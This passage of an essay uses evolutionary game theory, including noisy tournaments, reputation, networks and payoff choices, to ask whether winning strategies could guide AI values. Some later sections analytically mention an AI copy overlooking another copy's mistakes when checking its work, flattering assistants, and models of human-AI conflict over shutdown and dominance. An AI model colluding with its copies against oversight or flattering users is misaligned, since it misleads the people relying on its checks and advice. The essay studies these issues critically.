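Harper and colleagues also ran their tournament of 176 strategies with errors in 5 per cent of moves. The winner, DBS, builds a model of its opponent and tries to tell accidental defections from real changes in behaviour. It came first in at least three-quarters of the 50,000 repetitions, with a median score of 2.57 points a round. Two strategies that the researchers had trained at the same error rate came next. Several versions of generous tit for tat competed, but none reached the top fifteen. At a 1 per cent error rate, DBS did not win with its default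 settings.

Which strategy wins can depend on the range of error rates that researchers include. Glynatsi and Knight first drew error rates from between 0 and 100 per cent, and a strategy called Grumpy had the best median rank. When they kept only the tournaments with error rates below 50 per cent, another strategy, MEM2, led. In the later version of the study, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper concentrated on error rates of up to 10 per cent, and DBS led. The narrower ranges are more sensible, since above 50 per cent a program does the opposite of what it chose more often than not. But researchers still have to choose a range before they can identify a winner.

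### Mistakes about reputation

Mistakes can also upset cooperation between people who never meet again. In models of indirect reciprocity, people help those with a good reputation, so helping one person can later bring help from a stranger. Each model needs a rule for judging behaviour. Typically, refusing to help someone damages your reputation only if that person is in good standing. Earlier research had identified eight such rules, known as the leading eight, that sustain cooperation when everyone agrees about each person's reputation.

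Now suppose opinions are private. Ana wrongly believes Carl has behaved badly, so she refuses to help him. Ben thinks well of Carl, so Ana's refusal looks unjustified to him, and he later refuses to help her. Anyone who still thinks well of Ana will then disapprove of Ben. One mistaken opinion has led to several disagreements, even though everyone followed the same rule.

In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) found that most of the leading eight rules were no longer stable once people could misperceive each other's actions. Even where one of the rules evolved, cooperation could fall considerably when errors were common.

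Later researchers have proposed several ways to keep cooperation stable despite mistakes. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, replaced the labels "good" and "bad" with a numerical score, so that one misjudged action need not ruin a reputation. With this change, four of the rules kept cooperation stable even when information was private and unreliable. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculated how much gossip a population needs to agree enough for stable cooperation. This solution depends on reasonably accurate gossip, because biased gossip can help or hinder cooperation depending on the direction of the bias.

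Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, found that people can reach agreement without gossip or a central authority if each of them judges others on several observations and tolerates some bad actions. They sum up the method as "look twice, forgive once". It resembles generous tit for tat, but it requires enough information about each person to look more than once.

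### How much forgiveness?

The right amount of forgiveness depends on how often players make mistakes. The limit of 1/3 for generous tit for tat assumes that errors are vanishingly rare. If each move goes wrong with probability e, the same reasoning with the standard payoffs gives a limit of

q = 1 − (2 − e)/((1 − 2e)(3 + e)).

The limit is about 0.29 when e is 5 per cent and 0.23 when it is 10 per cent. It falls because errors weaken the link between what a player does and how its partner responds, so a player loses less by defecting. The limit is also lower in shorter matches. Without errors, it is 0.26 when w = 0.9 and reaches zero when w = 2/3, the value below which an alternator can beat even ordinary tit for tat.

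Yet frequent errors also give players more to forgive. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper recommend more generosity in noisy tournaments and less in short matches. Some winners of their error-free tournaments never cooperated after an opponent defected, but no winners of the noisy ones behaved this way. The advice to be more generous is consistent with the falling limit, because a tournament strategy needs to score well against a particular set of opponents, whereas the limit describes how much a whole population can forgive before defecting becomes advantageous. Developers can therefore use a simulation to choose a degree of forgiveness for a given error rate, match length and set of opponents, but they need to know whether the AI system will face similar conditions.

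A defender of the argument from simulation can reply that the exact setting matters less than the general pattern. Generous tit for tat, contrite tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift all respond to a defection and later return to cooperation. So do many strategies that do well in noisy tournaments, and tolerating some bad actions also helps in models of reputation. If retaliation combined with forgiveness succeeds in models with such different assumptions, that is better evidence than any single tournament.

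The pattern has exceptions. At 5 per cent noise, Harper and colleagues' ninth-placed strategy was a version of tit for tat that defects for the rest of the match once its opponent has defected twice in a row. When Glynatsi, Knight and Harper combined errors with random endings, their top fifteen included Grudger, which never forgives a defection.

The pattern also covers rules that most people would judge differently from one another. Contrite tit for tat tracks who was at fault, and a player that did wrong accepts retaliation. Generous tit for tat forgives at random, whether the defection was an accident or an attempt at exploitation. Win-stay lose-shift responds only to its own payoff, and after defecting by accident it keeps exploiting an unconditional cooperator. A developer who wanted to train an AI system to be "forgiving" would have to choose among these rules using more than their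 scores.

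## How much depends on who meets whom?

The evolutionary models described so far mostly assume a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet and copy everyone else. People and animals deal mainly with neighbours, relatives, colleagues and friends. Population structure, the pattern of who interacts with whom and who copies whom, can determine whether cooperators thrive or disappear, even when the payoffs stay the same and nobody remembers past moves.

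### Assortment

In a simple prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gives up c of its own payoff to give the other player a larger benefit b, while a defector does neither. In a well-mixed population, both types meet cooperators equally often, so they receive the same amount of help, but only cooperators give up c. Under the replicator dynamics, cooperators therefore die out, however large b is.

Now suppose that a player meets someone with the same strategy with probability r, and otherwise meets someone at random. If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability r + (1 − r)x and a defector's partner with probability (1 − r)x. The difference is r. Cooperators therefore receive rb more than defectors on average and pay c more, so they spread if

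rb > c.

This tendency of like to meet like is called assortment. The inequality has the form of Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in the 1960s to explain why animals help their relatives. In Hamilton's version, r is genetic relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If b is three times c, selection favours helping a sibling but not a cousin. Kinship is one source of assortment, and *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks* lists networks as another, because cooperators who stay next to each other receive more than their share of help.

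A little assortment also helps reciprocators spread when they are rare. When w = 0.9 and meetings are random, tit for tat must start with more than 1/17 of the population to spread among permanent defectors. With assortment r, a very rare tit-for-tat player averages 9 + 21r points and the defectors average 10. Once r exceeds 1/21, tit for tat can spread from any starting share.

### Cooperators on a grid

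In 1992 Martin Nowak and the ecologist Robert May showed that location alone could keep cooperators from dying out. May describes their model in *Necessity and Chance*. Each cell of a square grid holds a player that always cooperates or always defects. In every generation, each player plays its eight neighbours and itself. Playing itself makes sense if each cell represents a group holding a territory. The cell then goes to whichever player scored highest among the occupant and its neighbours. A player scores R = 1 when both cooperate and T, which is more than 1, when it defects on a cooperator. The other two payoffs are zero.

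In a two-by-two block of cooperators surrounded by defectors, each cooperator scores 4, from three neighbours and itself. The best-placed defectors next to the block touch two cooperators and score 2T, so the block grows if T is below 2. In a large square of defectors surrounded by cooperators, a defector at a corner touches five cooperators and scores 5T. Cooperators with no defectors around them score 9, so the corner advances if T is above 1.8.

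When T is between 1.8 and 2, then, cooperators and defectors can each invade the other's territory. Clusters grow, collide and break up indefinitely, and the share of cooperators fluctuates around 0.318 for almost any starting arrangement.

A year later, Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that Nowak and May's players all changed strategy at the same instant, which few societies do. They reran one of Nowak and May's cases, a 99-by-99 grid of cooperators with a single defector in the centre, but let at most one player change at a time. Everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations, and every other starting arrangement that contained a defector ended the same way. When players acted on out-of-date scores, some cooperation returned, and longer delays produced more of it.

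Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied with a wider set of simulations. They scattered the players irregularly, added chance to the contest for each cell and let players change one at a time. May reports that cooperators and defectors still coexisted over a broad range of values of T. This supports the general claim that location can sustain cooperation, but it doesn't overturn Huberman and Glance's result for the particular case they tested, where T was close to the value at which clusters of cooperators stop growing.

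Later work gives more support to the worry behind the objection. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, systematically varied the game, the network and the rule by which players change strategy. They concluded that the effect of spatial structure depends on that rule, contrary to established opinion.

### More benefit than neighbours

Can we say in advance which networks favour cooperation? In 2006, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found an approximate answer for players who each have about k neighbours. A cooperator pays c for every neighbour and gives each of them b. Selection favours cooperation if

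b/c > k.

Here, selection "favours" cooperation if a lone cooperator in a population of N has more than a 1/N chance of eventually taking over, and a lone defector has less. A lone newcomer would have a 1/N chance if strategies made no difference. In a population of 500 that is 0.2 per cent, so a lone cooperator may nearly always fail even when selection favours cooperation. The derivation assumes a large population in which the game has only a small effect on each player's overall fitness.

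The rule depends on how strategies spread. In the version that gives b/c > k, called death–birth updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete to fill the gap, with better odds for those with higher payoffs. When a cooperator competes with a defector, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours, because cooperators cluster. It gains b from that extra neighbour and loses c for each of its k neighbours, so its advantage is b − kc. With four neighbours and a cost of 1, the cooperator is 1 point ahead if the benefit is 5 and 1 point behind if it is 3.

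Birth–death updating reverses the order. The program first picks a player to reproduce, again with better odds for high payoffs, and the offspring replaces a random neighbour. The outcome depends on the contest between neighbouring cooperators and defectors. Among their other neighbours, the cooperator still has one more cooperator than the defector does, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same help, but only the cooperator gives up payoff to help others, so no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

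Ohtsuki and colleagues also studied imitation, in which a randomly chosen player keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, and is more likely to choose a strategy that earns more. The table covers all three rules for players with four neighbours and a cost of 1.

| How strategies spread | Condition for cooperation | Benefit of 5 | Benefit of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | b/c > k | Favoured | Favoured |
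| Imitation | b/c > k + 2 | Not favoured | Favoured |
| Birth–death | None | Not favoured | Not favoured |

Mathematicians have since extended the rule to less regular networks. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) allows some ties to be stronger than others and replaces k with an "effective" number of neighbours. Uneven ties could help cooperation in human societies, since most people have many acquaintances but few close ties. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* lets some players reconsider their strategies more often than others. The benefit needed for cooperation falls if well-connected players reconsider less often than the rest, and rises if they reconsider more often.

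Structure can also work against cooperation. In 2004, Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli studied the snowdrift game, in which each of two stranded drivers would rather clear the road alone than stay stuck. The best reply is to do the opposite of what the other driver does, so some cooperators survive even in a well-mixed population. Hauert and Doebeli found that putting players on a grid often reduced cooperation and sometimes eliminated it. In the simulations on EvoLudo, Hauert's online collection, cooperators in this game form thin strands instead of the compact blocks that protect them in the prisoner's dilemma. In another EvoLudo example, where players can cooperate with any probability, the grid again makes them less ready to cooperate if all players update their strategies at the same time.

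### Do networks help people cooperate?

The largest test of these ideas with people found little benefit. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues placed 625 people on a grid with four neighbours each and 604 on an uneven network with 2 to 16 neighbours each. Many theorists expected more cooperation on the uneven network, because well-connected cooperators can earn a lot and attract imitators. In each round, players chose once whether to cooperate or defect with all their neighbours. For each cooperating neighbour, cooperators earned 7 points and defectors earned 10. Neither earned anything from defecting neighbours. According to *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), cooperation fell from about 60 per cent to about 35 per cent on both networks.

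The experiment also had a control condition in which players got new neighbours every round. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) reports that people cooperated on average 37 per cent of the time on the fixed grid and 29 per cent when the experimenters reshuffled it. On the uneven network, the figures were 41 and 32 per cent. Keeping the same neighbours may therefore have helped a little, but it did not produce the high cooperation that theory predicted for these payoffs.

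The likely reason is that people did not behave like the players in the network models, who usually copy neighbours who earn more. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that people responded to what their neighbours did and seemed to ignore how much those neighbours earned. People were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had just cooperated. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) put this behaviour into a model, along with some unconditional cooperators and defectors, and cooperation reached the same level on very different networks and in a well-mixed population. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) reached a similarly negative conclusion from 400 people playing on small grids, in 15 groups with fixed neighbours and 10 with changing ones.

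Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, did find a benefit from static networks. They varied the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) and the number of neighbours (k). Cooperation stayed high when b/c exceeded k, and declined when it didn't or when the experimenters shuffled the players.

This fits the formula of Ohtsuki and colleagues, but people could have produced the same pattern without copying successful neighbours. Players on a fixed network meet the same partners repeatedly, so they can also use direct reciprocity. When players must make the same choice towards all their neighbours, reciprocity is easier with fewer of them. If a player defects to punish one neighbour, this also hurts one other neighbour if the player has two, but five others if the player has six. The experiment is good evidence that fixed networks can help people cooperate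 under some conditions, but weaker evidence about why they help.

People can also choose their partners. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) reports that cooperation stayed high when players could change their connections often, because they dropped defectors and sought out cooperators. Cooperation failed when players could change their connections only occasionally. Cooperators were grouped together by the players' own decisions, which a fixed grid does not represent.

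### When the winners help only their own group

Clustering can also favour a less attractive kind of cooperation. In 2006, Ross Hammond and Axelrod published a simulation of ethnocentrism, by which they meant favouring one's own group. Their agents live on a 50-by-50 grid whose edges join up. Each has one of four colours and two inherited rules, one for dealing with its own colour and one for dealing with the others. The four possible types are ethnocentric agents, who help only their own colour; humanitarians, who help everyone; selfish agents, who help no one; and traitors, who help only other colours. The colours have no other effect.

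The grid starts empty, and each round has four steps. First, a newcomer with random traits arrives in an empty cell. Next, each agent starts with a 12 per cent chance of reproducing and decides whether to help each adjacent agent. Giving help lowers the giver's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the recipient's by 3. Each agent then has its resulting chance of producing one offspring in an adjacent cell, if one is empty. The offspring inherits its parent's traits, apart from rare mutations. Finally, every agent has a 10 per cent chance of dying. Agents cannot remember one another, so reciprocity plays no part.

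Newcomers are equally likely to be any of the four types, yet after 2,000 rounds about three-quarters of the agents were ethnocentric. Help within the group spreads because offspring settle beside their parents, so an agent that helps same-coloured neighbours is often helping relatives that share its rules. Ethnocentric agents gain their advantage over humanitarians at the borders between colours. When an ethnocentric agent meets a humanitarian of another colour, it receives help without giving any, so it gains 3 points while the humanitarian loses 1. Two humanitarians would gain 2 points each.

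Shultz, Hartshorn and Kaznatcheev, in *Why Is Ethnocentrism More Common Than Humanitarianism?*, call the simulation compelling and say it suggests that ethnocentrism may have evolved biologically without complex thought. That is a reasonable explanation of where a prejudice might come from. But should we use the strategies that win in simulations as a guide to the values an AI system should have?

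Few people would accept this result as a reason to train AI systems to help only their own group, particularly since the colours in the model mean nothing. We could instead reject the model as unrealistic, perhaps because offspring need not live next to their parents, but the same objection would apply to the results that favour cooperation. Nowak and May's cooperators survive because strategies spread to adjacent cells, and the rule b/c > k relies on the same kind of clustering.

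A more promising reply is that ethnocentrism won only because it supported cooperation, and that cooperation is the value to keep. Hammond and Axelrod found that when helping requires an especially large sacrifice, favouring one's own group can be necessary to sustain cooperation. But *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* finds that more cooperation evolves when the groups are removed from the model, and that the original results are sensitive to the geographical assumptions.

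That is a good reason to prefer a world without group labels, but only for people who already value help. Someone who simply adopts whatever wins has no reason to choose one model over the other.

### Which structure fits AI agents?

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues put large language models in the positions that people had occupied in the 2012 study, with the same payoffs and networks. In each round, every agent received a summary of its neighbours' last choices and earnings. On the grid, the nine models produced very different levels of cooperation despite identical incentives. Removing some of a model's trained restrictions also changed the results. The researchers used a version of Llama 4 for the remaining tests because its average behaviour was closest to people's.

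| Average cooperation | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 37% | 29% |
| Grid, reshuffled each round | 29% | 24% |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 41% | 31% |
| Uneven network, reshuffled each round | 32% | 36% |

Cooperation was higher with fixed neighbours on the grid but lower on the uneven network, so these figures don't show a consistent benefit from structure. The agents resembled people partly because of how the researchers chose the model. The resemblance is also limited, since individual people differed much more from one another than the agents did, and the agents responded to their neighbours' choices differently from how people did.

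Every agent in the Llama 4 runs was a copy of the same model. If they had all cooperated, each would have earned 7 points per neighbour per round, yet they cooperated at most 36 per cent of the time. Assortment gives cooperative strategies an advantage when higher payoffs lead to more copies, but it does not make an agent cooperate. This experiment did not copy the successful agents or remove the others.

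Outside the laboratory, many AI agents are also copies of a few models, but this raises r above zero only if copies meet each other more often than other agents meet them. Suppose one model runs 60 per cent of all agents and they meet at random. Its copies meet each other 60 per cent of the time, but other agents meet them just as often and receive just as much of their help, so r is zero. If instead half of each agent's interactions are with teammates that run the same model and the other half are with agents at random, r is 1/2. Cooperators would then have a higher average payoff than defectors whenever b is more than twice c. Copies with different instructions may behave differently, which would lower r.

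Even when assortment is high, the agents' cooperation may not benefit anyone else. An AI system that checks the work of another copy of itself and overlooks the mistakes is cooperating in the game's sense. Agents could also use a model's name or developer to decide whom to help, as they use colours in Hammond and Axelrod's simulation, and people would not carry that label.

AI models also don't spread the way strategies do in the network models. A company can replace every copy of a model at once, and a customer can compare products from the whole market instead of copying a neighbour. The rule b/c > k would then no longer apply, although agents that work in teams of copies could still benefit from assortment. Unlike the players on Nowak and May's grid, developers can build teams from one model or several, and they can decide whether an agent learns which model it is dealing with. If they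 then simulated which values do best, the result would depend partly on those decisions.

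## How much depends on the payoff numbers?

Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are one of many sets in the order T > R > P > S. The order alone makes defection the better move in a single game, but the outcome of the iterated game also depends on the size of the gaps between the payoffs.

### Same order, different result

Raising T from 5 to 5.9 while keeping the other payoffs fixed doesn't change their order, and R is still more than the average of T and S, which is now 2.95. But the continuation probability that tit for tat needs to resist an alternator, (T − R)/(R − S), rises from 0.67 to 0.97, so matches must last 30 rounds on average instead of three. In a long match with very rare errors, the share of defections that generous tit for tat can safely overlook also falls, from one in three to one in thirty.

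Raising P from 1 to 2 makes it harder for tit for tat to get started. At w = 0.9, it must begin with more than 2/9 of the population to spread among permanent defectors, compared with 1/17 before, because the defectors now do better against each other. Once tit for tat is common, it still needs a w of 2/3 to hold its ground.

Doubling all four payoffs, or adding 10 to each, would not change these thresholds, because they depend only on the relative sizes of the gaps between payoffs. To apply the results to AI systems, someone would have to measure those relative sizes. Knowing that an agent would rather exploit a partner than cooperate isn't enough, because it shows only that T is above R, not by how much.

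### Stag hunts and snowdrifts

Changing the order of the payoffs produces a different game. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or each settle for a hare alone. It is also called the assurance game, because each player wants to cooperate if assured that the other will. Cutting T from 5 to 2 in Axelrod's table gives the version in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Swapping P and S instead gives the snowdrift game, in which a player facing a defector does better by cooperating.

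| Game | T | R | P | S | One-shot play in a well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Defectors take over |
| **Stag hunt** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Whichever type starts above half takes over |
| **Snowdrift** | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | One-third cooperate and two-thirds defect |

If x is the share of cooperators, cooperators in this stag hunt average 3x and defectors average 1 + x. Cooperation can therefore spread without memory or repeated meetings, provided more than half the players cooperate at the start. In simulations of a one-off stag hunt, *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) found that most pairings of learning agents converged on the stag, but two AI agents playing each other settled on the hare at every setting.

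In the snowdrift game, cooperators average 1 + 2x points and defectors 5x, where x is the share of cooperators in the population. Cooperators therefore become more common when they make up less than a third of the population and less common when they make up more. At the balance point everyone averages 5/3 points, although they would all get 3 if everyone cooperated. Neither cooperating nor defecting wins, so the result is hard to use as support for training either one into an AI.

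The iterated prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt when the choice between tit for tat and permanent defection is treated as a single move. If w, the weight of each round relative to the one before, is 0.9, the payoffs (T = 14, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 9) are in stag-hunt order. At w = 0.4, they are in prisoner's dilemma order. A researcher who sets w may therefore also be choosing which game is simulated.

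Even a familiar conflict can fit more than one game. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses nuclear weapons as an example. Suppose building them costs 1, and a country that builds them alone can take 2 from its rival. Each country then does better by building, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. But under certain assumptions about mutual destruction, deciding whether to use the weapons is a stag hunt, because each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained.

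### What is a payoff?

The numbers in these tables can stand for at least three things. In an evolutionary model, a payoff determines how many copies a strategy makes. In a theory of rational choice, it measures how far an outcome satisfies a player's preferences. A payoff can also stand for welfare, meaning how well things go for the player.

A model's predictions depend partly on whether players use payoffs to decide whom to copy or to choose their own moves. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* points out that players who copy successful neighbours must have a limited understanding of the game. Players who understood it would compare what they themselves could earn from each move.

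In the model that introduced the Bayesian Reciprocator, Kleiman-Weiner et al. distinguish what a player prefers from what makes it likely to be copied. In one of their examples, a donor can give up 1 unit of payoff to give another player 3. Their Altruistic player values everyone's payoff as much as its own, so giving raises its utility by 2. But selection depends on its own payoff, which falls by 1, so giving makes it less likely to be copied even though it prefers to give.

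Satisfying a preference doesn't necessarily improve welfare either, because people sometimes want things that are bad for them. An AI system might have preferences but no welfare at all. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect future systems to pursue goals but don't assume that these systems will be conscious or able to feel pleasure and pain.

If reciprocators earn higher payoffs than defectors in a simulation, it doesn't follow that reciprocity makes agents better off, because that inference uses "payoffs" in two senses. The simulation supports the claim that reciprocators earn more if "payoffs" means the number of copies an agent leaves. But the claim that higher payoffs make agents better off is plausible only if "payoffs" means welfare.

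Suppose we add a second number to each cell of the payoff table to record welfare. The replicator dynamics uses only the original number, so the same strategies spread whatever the welfare numbers are. To conclude anything about welfare, we need separate evidence that the strategies that get copied also make someone's life go better. AI products that get copied could easily fail to do this. A company might deploy more copies of an assistant that flatters its users, because they enjoy the praise and keep paying, even if the flattery leads them into bad decisions.

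### Which game would humans and AI play?

Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, describes a situation in which humanity and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities or better, are each vulnerable to the other. Totschnig models this as an assurance game, in which both sides gain more from mutual cooperation than from dominance. Totschnig concludes that humanity should surrender first if the AGI is likely enough to have cooperative motives, and considers the required probability fairly moderate. Mossakowski and Grass (2026) discuss this model in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*.

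A simplified calculation shows how much this depends on the payoffs. Let p be the probability that the AGI is cooperative, in which case it responds to surrender by cooperating and to resistance by fighting. Otherwise it fights whatever humanity does. Surrender then gives humanity R with probability p and S with probability 1 − p, while resistance gives it P. Surrender is better if

p > (P − S)/(R − S).

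With the stag-hunt numbers in the table (which are not Totschnig's), p must be above 1/3 for surrender to be the better choice. But S is now the outcome if humanity surrenders to a hostile AGI, which could be extinction. If we set S at −100, the game is still an assurance game, but p must be above 98 per cent. If we know that the AGI has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, p is zero and surrender is a mistake at any value of S below P.

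Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and AI systems as a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that under current law, humans and AI systems with conflicting goals would both have reason to attack, even though conflict would leave everyone worse off. Humans would want to shut down systems with unwanted goals, and a system that has been shut down can't achieve its goals. They propose changing the game's payoffs by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and bring basic claims for harm. The systems would then gain from trade and have something to lose if they broke the law.

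Choosing the assurance game instead would be justified only if the AGI preferred living alongside people to dominating them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) suggests two possible grounds for that preference. It argues that humans will benefit from the relationship only if they have enough leverage over the AI or the AI is sufficiently aligned with them. Human leverage comes from what the AI needs from people and the penalties they can impose on it, and the paper expects this leverage to become insufficient as AI grows more capable.

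If that is right, the assurance game will eventually apply only if the AI is aligned. It could still help explain how an aligned AI and humanity might come to trust each other. But using the game's cooperative outcome to justify giving AI cooperative values would be circular, because the payoffs already assume the AI has them.

Mossakowski and Grass reject Totschnig's model for a different reason. They think it is too static, since each side moves only once and can only attack or surrender. They are more interested in games where each player tries to maximise the other's payoff. A player with that aim does better by cooperating even in Axelrod's table, because cooperating gives the other player 3 points instead of 0 if the other cooperates, and 5 instead of 1 if the other defects. But each side would have to know what the other values, believe that its concern is returned and be able to detect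 betrayal. Mossakowski and Grass say that current AI development meets none of these conditions.

### Testing many games at once

If the choice of payoffs can decide the result, a sceptic may suspect that modellers choose the payoffs that give the answer they want. One good reply is to test a strategy on many different games. Kleiman-Weiner et al. did this with a program, the Game Generator, that creates a new decision for every interaction. One player chooses whether to give up some of its own payoff to help another, and can always do nothing. The program randomly varies the gains and losses, the number of options, and whether two or three players take part.

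The Bayesian Reciprocator values another player's payoff in proportion to its belief that the other player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. If it can give up 1 unit of payoff to give someone else 3, it does so when this belief is above 1/3. The belief starts at 1/2, and the Reciprocator updates it as it observes others' actions.

The researchers put Bayesian Reciprocators in a population of ten with Selfish and Altruistic players, where types with higher payoffs were more likely to spread. Selfish players were the most common when pairs met once or twice, but Bayesian Reciprocators were when pairs met three or more times. With nine meetings, Bayesian Reciprocators stayed ahead of Selfish players until error rates reached about 30 per cent. They also did well when players never met twice, if enough of their actions were public. If players misperceived at least 7.5 per cent of those actions,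 Selfish players won.

This is much better evidence than a result from a single payoff table, but the researchers still made some important choices. The Game Generator always makes the benefit of helping larger than the cost, so it tests the strategy across different gains from cooperation but not when cooperation produces no gain. The researchers also chose the competitors, and the Bayesian Reciprocator's initial beliefs covered every type in the competition, so it never faced a kind of player it had not considered. They set its initial belief at 1/2 to encourage cooperation, though other values gave similar results.

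A test on the iterated prisoner's dilemma partly addressed the choice of competitors. The Bayesian Reciprocator outcompeted the established simple strategies at nearly all the settings tested, but permanent defection still won when matches were shortest and the benefit of cooperating was lowest relative to its cost.

### Letting costs arise from computation

Another reply is to let the agents' actions determine the costs. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) filled a simulated world with 16,384 short programs made of random bytes. In each period, every program receives 24 units of energy and joins a partner in a shared memory. Each instruction uses one unit, and a program with more energy runs more often. There is no command for reproduction, so a program can reproduce only if it evolves code that writes a copy of itself over its partner.

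Programs can also execute an instruction called STEAL, which takes energy from the partner but loses a fifth of it in the transfer. If copying uses 11 units of energy and a program that steals takes 16, the payoffs for a single meeting are T = 25.8, R = 13, P = 9.8 and S = −3, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

Self-copying programs emerged, and stealing stayed rare even though partners met at random and could not remember each other. Theft drained the energy that both programs needed to run, so thieves could run out before they finished copying themselves. Programs that didn't steal could save energy and run faster in later meetings. In another test, the researchers varied how much a thief took and how much of it was lost. Making theft more efficient did not consistently produce more thieves. They averaged between 17 and 21 per cent of the population at each level of efficiency.

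But the researchers still had to write the rules of this world. They excluded theft without any loss because two thieves would then do as well as two cooperators, which would remove the dilemma. The timing of reproduction could also reverse the result. In a simplified model with fixed payoffs, defectors took over if reproduction depended on players' energy after an interaction, and cooperators took over if it depended on their energy before. When timing and strategy evolved together, cooperators took over if mutual defection used up energy or left it unchanged. If mutual defection added energy, cooperators kept a substantial share of the population but did not take over.

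The outcome also depended on which program supplied the energy to run each instruction. In a further experiment, programs could share or steal energy in fixed amounts of 16 units. Stealing spread through much of the population when each instruction drew energy from the program that ran it, but sharing dominated when the energy came from the program whose memory the instruction used.

Jha and colleagues count a program as cooperative if it doesn't steal while copying itself, and they acknowledge that this does not make it harmless. A cooperative program still reproduces by overwriting its partner. If the copying succeeds, the energy it didn't steal goes to its new copy.

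## Does selection pick out one way to behave?

Even if researchers agreed on the payoffs, the error rate and who meets whom, a developer could use the simulation to choose a value to train into an AI only if selection favoured one way of behaving, or one family of similar ways. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, many different ways of behaving can last, and some of them are unfair.

### Almost any arrangement can last

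Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could gain by switching strategies while the other keeps theirs. Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium when w is at least 2/3, and two permanent defectors are in equilibrium at any w. According to the folk theorem, if w is high enough, equilibria also exist for almost any pair of average payoffs that the players' moves could produce, provided each player gets at least what it can guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma that guarantee is P, because a player who always defects never gets less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, as a result, every rate of mutual cooperation from zero to 100 per cent occurs in some equilibrium.

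In one unfair example with the standard payoffs, Ana and Ben both cooperate in odd rounds, and in even rounds Ana defects while Ben cooperates. Ana averages 4 points a round and Ben 1.5. If either departs from this schedule, both defect for the rest of the match.

At w = 0.9, Ben would do worse by rebelling. From an odd round onwards, he expects 15.8 points if he keeps to the schedule and 14 if he breaks it. From an even round onwards, when Ana is about to exploit him, he expects 14.2 points if he puts up with it and 10 if he doesn't. Ana would lose even more by breaking the schedule. The arrangement holds whenever w is at least about 0.84. The same threat can enforce full cooperation whenever w is at least 1/2, so the fair arrangement is also stable in shorter matches, but in long matches both arrangements are equilibria.

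Requiring that players would actually want to carry out their threats doesn't narrow the set of equilibria much. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a version of the folk theorem covers these stricter equilibria too. Tit for tat, however, generally fails the stricter test. If one tit-for-tat player somehow defected against another, the second would do better to let it pass than to start a cycle of retaliation.

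### Why populations keep moving

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no pure strategy, meaning one that never leaves a move to chance, passes Maynard Smith's test for evolutionary stability. Two strategies that always cooperate with each other may treat a third differently, and which of them does better then depends on that third strategy. If so, the test doesn't identify an equilibrium that evolution would favor over the others.

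In a population of tit for tat with a few players of tit for two tats, everyone cooperates and earns the same. Their scores diverge if an occasional player uses suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round and copies its opponent after that. Against this player, tit for tat retaliates and gets stuck in alternating defections, which earn it 23.7 points at w = 0.9. Tit for two tats ignores the opening defection and earns 27. It therefore grows relative to tit for tat as long as suspicious players keep appearing.

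García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, describe how such ties can lead to the collapse of cooperation in a whole population. Unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance in a population of tit for tat. Permanent defectors, who cannot invade a population made up only of tit for tat, can then exploit the unconditional cooperators. With the standard payoffs and w = 0.9, a rare defector outscores everyone else once unconditional cooperators exceed 4/9 of the population.

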